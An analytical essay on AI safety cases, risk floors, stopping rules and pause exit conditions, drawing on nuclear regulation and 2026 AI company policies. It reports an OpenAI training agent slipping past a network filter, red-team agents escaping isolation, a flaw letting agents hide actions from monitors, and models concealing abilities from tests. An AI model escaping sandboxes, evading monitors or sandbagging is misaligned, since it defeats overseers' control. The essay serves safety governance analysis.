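Engineers can't wait 3,000 years to approve a reactor, so they make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides an untestable claim into smaller, testable claims.

Suppose a company claims that a model in training will not attack outside computers because an attack would have to get past three barriers: the model's environment has no route to the internet, a monitor detects attempts to find one, and staff can stop the run within minutes. If each barrier fails at most once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, an attack gets through at most once in a million. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 failure-free trials for each barrier, or 900 altogether. Testing the whole system directly would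 take about three million trials.

This benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one flaw lets the model defeat all three, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, however well each barrier does in its own tests. A capable model might search for such a flaw, a risk that doesn't arise with physical faults such as a leaking pipe.

Nuclear regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. HSE's 1988 document put the yearly chance that plant failures would cause an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million. Because the calculation left out several factors that HSE couldn't yet quantify, HSE widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. In the 1992 revision, it judged that good design could keep human error and similar factors from increasing the probability of large releases as much as tenfold. It based this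 judgement on training, automatic shutdown systems and the time operators would have to think, rather than on accident records.

The allowance made for mistakes in a safety argument can affect the overall risk estimate more than the argument's own calculation. For example, a safety case might conclude that a regime has a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.01%, but the risk would be 5% if the argument contained a serious mistake.

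| Chance that the argument is sound | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.015% |
| 99% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.51% |

A government with a limit of 0.1% should approve the regime only if it is at least 98% confident in the argument. If the argument has a one in ten chance of being mistaken, lowering the calculated risk from 0.01% to 0.001% would barely help. Having independent reviewers look for mistakes would help much more.

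OpenAI applied a similar burden of proof to its own work in August 2026, when it required evidence that a training run was safe, not just a lack of proof that it was dangerous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs, tested its safeguards and sought "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". To turn that evidence into a safety case, OpenAI would also have to state what it is supposed to establish, because "more evidence" is a comparative standard and a safety case needs an absolute one, such as "acceptably safe". A safety case therefore gives a regulator a better way to check whether a safety floor has been met, but somebody still has to decide where to set it.

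### Do company frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that AI companies are far from meeting this standard. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but it presents only its three authors' views. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company considered acceptable or set out a process for estimating it.

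Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They think most frameworks attempt the first task and largely ignore the last. Anthropic's policy, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the danger was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues argue that an estimate of total risk should still include a poorly understood danger, and should be more uncertain because of it. They also point out that companies often treat test results as an upper bound on what a model can do, when they are a lower bound, since a later user may get more out of the model or the model may hide its abilities.

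Small chances of failure at each step add up to a larger chance of failure overall. Suppose a new model has a dangerous capability. There is a 90% chance that the company has thought of that kind of capability, a 90% chance that its tests then detect it, and a 90% chance that its safeguards then hold. The chance that all three steps succeed is only about 73%. A company that reports only the figure for its safeguards implies a 10% chance that the danger gets through, when the real chance is about 27%.

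Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers even if the numbers are guesses. The Frontier Model Forum explains that estimates for AI are mostly qualitative because developers lack the long record of failures that nuclear engineers use. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but not to withhold a range. HSE published a rough allowance for what it could not calculate, so critics could argue that ten was too low, which they can't do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". A stronger objection to the proposal is that if companies are under heavy pressure to play down their risks, as the essay says, they will also guess low, so outsiders would need to make or check the estimates.

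Some of the essay's evidence is out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the frameworks it reviewed. Anthropic's risk reports now cover overall risk, which partly answers the objection. The three authors also suspect that an honest account would show that the absolute risk is unacceptable. They start from the view that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current knowledge. Readers who doubt this will find the suspicion less convincing than the criticism of the frameworks, which doesn't depend on that view.

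### Excluding what fails and ranking the rest

An organisation can combine the two kinds of standard by setting a floor first and then comparing the options that meet it. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes this for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The organisation first excludes any use that seriously infringes fundamental rights, breaks the law, clearly discriminates or gives people no independent way to correct a mistake. High scores elsewhere can't make up for failing one of these tests. It then compares the remaining options on accuracy, errors by group, cost and similar criteria. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no trial of it. HSE's framework is similar in that it sets an upper limit and weighs costs and benefits below it.

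We can try the rule on three regimes from earlier examples. D has a yearly risk of 0.1% and 30 wrongful licence refusals, E has 0.5% and 10, and H has 0.6% and 35.

| Floor: highest yearly risk allowed | Regimes that pass | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | D, E and H | D or E, depending on the weights |
| 0.3% | D | D |
| 0.05% | none | nothing |

With a floor of 0.3%, the rule settles the choice between D and E, which the partial ranking could not, because it doesn't trade risk against refusals at all. It would select D even if D wrongly refused 3,000 licences a year while E refused none and cut its risk to 0.31%. No expert can distinguish 0.31% from 0.29%, so a sharp floor on an uncertain number can make a large practical difference depend on noise. A floor works better where people can observe whether a regime meets it, as with a requirement that some official have the legal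 power to stop a training run.

Ahn would withhold approval when no option passes. This makes sense for uses of AI, since a hospital that rejects every diagnostic system still has its doctors. A country can't do the same with oversight regimes, because having no rules is also a regime and would probably fail too. With a floor of 0.05%, if the country in the table refused to adopt anything that failed, it would keep H by default, even though D and E are each better than H on both criteria.

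This could easily happen in practice. Ahn says that if an organisation can't determine whether a use meets an essential requirement, it must not record the requirement as met. That rule is sensible for a right of appeal, which either exists or doesn't. Applied to a limit of 0.1% a year, the rule would exclude every AI regime, since none has a clean record of 3,000 years and few people would be 98% sure of any safety case for one. As of October 2026, a floor that requires legally mandated outside audits to be already in operation would also exclude the EU, Illinois and White House regimes.

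The rule therefore needs a further instruction for choosing among regimes that all fail. A country could pick the one with the least risk, which would be D, or go back to weighing all the criteria, which might favour E. Both methods use a comparative ranking. The floor is still useful because it shows that the chosen regime is only a stopgap and that the country should keep looking for something better. It can also justify halting an activity during the search. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on its Astra and cyber models, and many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard.

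### Do floors turn into ceilings?

Another objection to floors is that people may treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of them. A company with a risk of 0.02% might put less effort into safety when it learns that the law permits 0.1%.

British industry has not generally behaved like this. HSE wrote in 2001 that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. Even agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), which had one of the worst records in 1999/2000, had a death rate of 1 in 12,984, about 13 times lower than the limit for workers. Workers at nuclear power stations usually averaged less than 2 mSv a year when the legal limit was 50. The ALARP duty may explain part of this, since it also applies below the limit. But HSE set its limits with the activities that are hardest to control in mind, so most employers would probably have met them anyway.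 Not everyone thinks industry applies the criteria properly. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues titled their paper *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

If companies treat a minimum safety standard as all they need to do, whether this does harm depends on how many of them were already exceeding it. Suppose six AI companies each add to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a new law limits each company's contribution to 0.1%.

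| | Total before the law | Total if every company moves to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies at 0.02%, one at 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| Two companies at 0.02%, four at 0.4% | 1.64% | 0.6% |

The law more than doubles the risk in the top row, where most companies were careful, and cuts it by almost two thirds in the bottom row. If the careful companies stayed at 0.02%, the law would reduce the total in both cases, to 0.2% and 0.44%.

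A duty like ALARP could hold the careful companies to their lower figure, but inspectors would need to know which further measures are reasonable. HSE relies heavily on established good practice to judge this, so an inspector can ask why a factory lacks guards that similar factories have. AI has far fewer established practices. In 2024 the *Grading Rubric* found that best practices did not yet exist for many ways of assessing and reducing AI risk.

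## When is a regime safe enough to stop improving it or to lift a restriction?

A country whose regime meets its safety floor still has to decide how much further to go. Valentini argues that people should know where the cut-off point of justice lies, if it has one, because knowing this helps them choose between further reform and the status quo. If a society is already fully just, so that further reform would add nothing, she thinks its members should be aware of that.

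A government usually stops reducing a risk before it runs out of ways to do so, but knowing the lowest achievable risk would still save work. If a government knew for certain that no regime could get the risk below 0.05% a year, and its own regime had reached that level, it could reject any proposal to lower the risk further without reading it. Without that knowledge, it has to keep reading proposals or find some other reason to stop.

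### Ending improvement and lifting a restriction

Valentini's choice between reform and the status quo covers only part of what governments have to decide. If a government stops trying to improve its rules, they stay in force and the risk stays roughly the same, but lifting a restriction allows something the rules used to forbid and can change the risk at once.

Lifting a restriction by mistake can also be harder to undo than stopping improvements too early. If a government stops improving regime B at a yearly risk of 1%, when a little more work would have reduced it to 0.8%, it runs an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk each year until somebody resumes the work. If it lifts a ban on publishing the parameters of very capable models, and the models turn out to be more dangerous than expected, it can restore the ban but can't get back the copies people have already downloaded.

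A regime can lift a restriction without stopping improvement, or the reverse. OpenAI lifted a restriction when it restarted the training of its most capable models in October 2026, but it went on improving its defences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it still has teams of its strongest models trying to break out of its training systems. A legislature that permanently bans a technology and never reviews the law has stopped improving its regime without lifting a restriction.

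### When another round costs more than it is worth

A follower of Sen could answer Valentini without naming a cut-off by saying that improvement should stop when no available change is worth its cost. Britain's ALARP duty is a stricter version of this rule. But a government seldom knows which changes are available until it has looked for them, and looking is expensive. Search theory, a branch of economics, deals with how long to keep looking when each search adds to the expense.

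Suppose a government examines proposals for a new oversight regime one at a time. Each turns out to be worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and examining one costs 0.02 on the same scale. The government can always adopt the best proposal it has seen so far, whose value is z. The next proposal beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance, or (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from another round is therefore:

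(1 − z) × (1 − z)/2 = (1 − z)²/2

The government should continue while the expected gain from another round is more than its cost of 0.02. The two are equal when (1 − z)² = 0.04, so it should stop once the score of the best proposal so far, z, reaches 0.8. It only needs to look one round ahead. The best proposal so far can only get better, which leaves less to gain from later rounds, so if the next round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be.

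| Lowest value the government accepts | Rounds needed on average | Average value adopted | Average value left after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A government that keeps searching until it finds a regime scoring at least 0.99 gets an almost perfect one, but spends twice as much on the search as any regime could be worth.

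The stopping value of 0.8 is a result of the comparison, not a chosen standard of safety, and it changes with the cost of looking. At a cost of 0.04 a round, it falls to about 0.72, so a regime worth 0.75 is good enough at that cost but not at the lower one. If AI tools halved the cost of drafting and testing rules, a government that had sensibly stopped might have reason to start again. The stopping value would be 1, the best regime possible, only if looking were free.

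The stopping point also depends on who pays. A company that runs its own safety programme bears the whole cost of each round but may get only a quarter of the benefit, since most of the people it protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders. It will stop when a quarter of the expected gain equals the cost of a round, 0.02, which happens at z = 0.6. Stopping there makes sense for the company, but the public would want it to continue to z = 0.8.

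To calculate when to stop, the government needs some idea of how good a regime could be. It assumed that the value of proposals ranges from 0 to 1. If the range is actually 0 to 1.2, the stopping value at a cost of 0.02 is about 0.98, and a government that stops at 0.8 has stopped too soon. This supports a weak version of Valentini's argument, because the right time to stop depends partly on how much better things could get. But a rough estimate is enough, and the government can revise it as proposals come in without knowing what a proposal worth 1.2 would contain.

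A decision to stop improving a regime is rarely final. A regime worth 0.9 when a government adopts it may be worth only 0.7 two years later because it no longer suits newer AI models, and then it is worth searching for a better one.

### When nobody can undo the harm

In the search example, the worst that can happen in any round is to waste 0.02. A catastrophe is a much larger loss, nobody can reverse it, and it becomes more likely the longer a country lives under a dangerous regime. If each year is independent of the others, the three invented regimes carry these risks:

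| Regime | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | about 64% |
| B | 1% | about 39% |
| C | 0.1% | about 5% |

Someone who weighs drawbacks against benefits one year at a time will stop improving a regime too early. Suppose people agree that the drawbacks of moving from B to C are as bad as adding 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The move lowers that chance by only 0.9 points in the first year, so it seems not worth making, but over 50 years it lowers it by almost 35 points. The comparative rule still works as long as whoever applies it counts the whole period for which the regime will last.

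Searching for a better regime also takes time, which is more dangerous to spend under a worse regime. A country under A faces a 2% chance of catastrophe each year it spends looking for something as good as C. If it can change its rules twice without much trouble, it should adopt B at once and keep looking.

Permanently ending improvement is hard to justify when the harm is irreversible. At a constant yearly risk, even a very small one, a catastrophe eventually becomes nearly certain. Under C, the chance of one passes 50% after about 700 years. If a country kept B but halved its yearly risk every ten years, the risk over 50 years would be about 18% instead of 39%.

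Still, a country might reach C and find that no further improvement was worth making. Under the comparative rule, it would stop there, with a one in 20 chance over 50 years of a disaster that kills at least a million people. Many people would say that this isn't safe enough. But so far the comparison has included only different ways of overseeing the same activity.

### Does "do not proceed" do the work of a floor?

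A comparativist can add the option of not building the dangerous systems. Suppose building them is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe within 50 years and −1,000 if there is one, while not building them is worth 0. The expected value of building is then about 46 under C, −334 under B and −599 under A.

A country that can choose only between A and B would pick B, because B is less dangerous. If it can also choose not to proceed, it rejects both, as it would if it had a floor. The comparison also implies a limit on risk, since building is better than not building only if the risk over 50 years is below 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%.

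| Benefit without a catastrophe | Loss from a catastrophe | Highest risk at which building is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Unlike a floor, this limit rises with the expected benefits. Someone who expects large enough benefits from AI will accept a coin toss, as in the middle row, while someone with a floor of 1% will refuse it regardless of the benefits. One practical reason to prefer the floor here is that many estimates of AI's benefits come from companies that want to proceed. If larger promised benefits justify larger risks, those companies have a reason to promise more. But a fixed floor can also be foolish, since a 1% floor would block a project with a 2% risk even if everyone agreed that the project would prevent a much worse disaster.

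The limit also depends on what happens if a company doesn't proceed. If a rival would then build the same systems with a 30% risk, holding back is worth 70 − 300, or −230, and the company does better by proceeding at any risk below 30%. The rival's carelessness raises the limit from 9% to 30%, much as a company may loosen its own policy when a competitor's safeguards are lax. So "do not proceed" can replace a floor only for those who can ensure that nobody builds the systems. All the countries able to build them could do this together, but a single company that holds back leaves the work to others.

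In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is closer to an absolute minimum standard than to a comparison. Someone who only compared outcomes might keep building as carefully as possible, because stopping might leave the world no safer if rivals carried on.

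### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index*, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at essentially all mental tasks. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories want the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

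Both conditions are absolute. Evidence that superintelligence had become much safer than it was in 2025 would not meet the scientific one. Proof that somebody could build it safely would not meet it either, because the consensus has to be that developers will build it safely. For example, the condition would remain unmet if a safe method existed but the leading companies found it too slow to use. The statement gives only the earliest point at which the ban may end, so a government could accept both conditions and still keep the ban after they were met.

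Pollsters could measure public support. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Given those figures, nobody could claim strong public buy-in for going ahead. But the statement doesn't set a threshold for "strong", and people would surely argue about whether 55% support for going ahead was enough.

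Scientific consensus is harder to measure because somebody has to decide whose opinion counts. Imagine that 900 of the 1,000 relevant researchers work for AI companies, and that 90% of them expect superintelligence to be safe, compared with 30% of the other 100. Overall, 84% expect it to be safe, which looks like a broad consensus, but 810 of those 840 researchers work for companies that would like the ban to end.

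An outsider can therefore tell that the conditions are far from met, but might not be able to tell when they are barely met. This weakness is tolerable in a temporary ban, because doubt about the conditions would normally keep the ban in place. A legislature putting the statement into law could reduce the doubt by naming a scientific body, a survey method and a percentage for each condition.

A permanent ban has no exit condition, so nobody has to judge whether one has been met. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A later Congress could still repeal the law, and its members would then have to decide for themselves what evidence of safety to ask for.

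### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was trying to identify a person from biographical clues for a training task. The agent was supposed to work offline, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had "performed additional red-teaming", which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses.

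This exit condition is much more definite than a scientific consensus, because it specifies a fault that engineers can repair and test. The red-teaming part is weaker. Read literally, it required OpenAI only to perform the tests, so it would have allowed OpenAI to restart even if its testers had broken out every time.

OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these weaknesses let the agents escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according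 to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI went beyond the literal condition by repairing what the agents found, and it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. There could still be a difficult way, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. Before the incident, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. It therefore restarted with stronger defences but a more modest, and probably more accurate, claim about them.

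With repeated testing, an unsafe system can meet an exit condition of this kind by chance. Suppose a system remains unsafe despite repairs, and each round of testing has an independent 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. A company that runs up to 12 rounds and restarts the system after the first clean one has a 46% chance of restarting it. If the company needs two clean rounds in a row, the chance falls below 3%. An exit condition should therefore specify what results testers must get and how many times.

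Outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had met its condition. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a separate pilot review. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

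OpenAI kept two restrictions after the pause. It said it would not resume training the model that had slipped past the filter. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access, and plans to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards. This condition is vaguer than the one for the pause, so outsiders will have even less to check when OpenAI decides it has been met.

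For later stages, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. Its internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. If companies published these documents before restarting training, outsiders could at least compare the stated exit condition with the evidence for it.

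### "An extra year or two"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The phrase gives a length of time without specifying what level of safety to reach.

It is hard to check whether a slowdown has added an extra year or two, because the extra time is measured from the date on which models would otherwise have reached those capabilities, and nobody will ever observe that date. If critical models arrive in 2030, supporters can say that the slowdown delayed them by two years, while critics can say that they would have arrived in 2030 anyway.

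A delay also does little to reduce long-term risk unless conditions improve before it ends. Suppose a country faces no risk during a two-year delay and then lives under regime B. Its risk over 50 years falls only from 39.5% to about 38.3%. If work done during the delay lets the country start under C instead, the risk falls to about 4.7%.

Amodei defines pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. Evaluators with employee-level access could see much that the public can't, but they would need to know what counts as adequate. In the November sequel, he proposes that regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports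 that he doesn't suggest values for them. An outsider couldn't tell whether a company had met this condition until the agency published the thresholds and the tests.

Anthropic has also taken voluntary steps. According to Diario TI, it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. For a future law, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. To check the 14-day wait, outsiders would need to know when training ended and what staff used the model for afterwards, so they would have to rely on Anthropic or its embedded evaluators.

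Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that once AI starts to improve itself, it might take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach an extreme level of capability, so the waits would total only 84 days. He also compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop.

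The comparison works if the driver can't see the edge in time to brake. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h cuts the distance by about 70%, which would be enough in thinner fog. For AI, the dispute is partly about how early tests can detect a dangerous capability and how quickly a company can stop once they do. A slower pace may be enough if tests give several months' warning, but no pace is safe if the first sign of danger is the disaster itself.

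In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees with Amodei that the risk should be made "very small" but thinks this will require many years of slowdown, not one or two. Cutting the risk of building superintelligence from 10% to 1%, for example, would take a little over three years if each year of work halved the risk, but about 22 years if each year removed only a tenth of the remaining risk. A fixed delay can therefore stand in for a safety condition only if people know roughly how fast the work reduces the risk.

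Lifland doubts that the United States is anywhere near that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. The pause would then end because the alternatives had become worse, even if superintelligence was no safer to build than before. An outsider could see that the talks had failed, but would find it much harder to judge whether China's leaders were determined to race.
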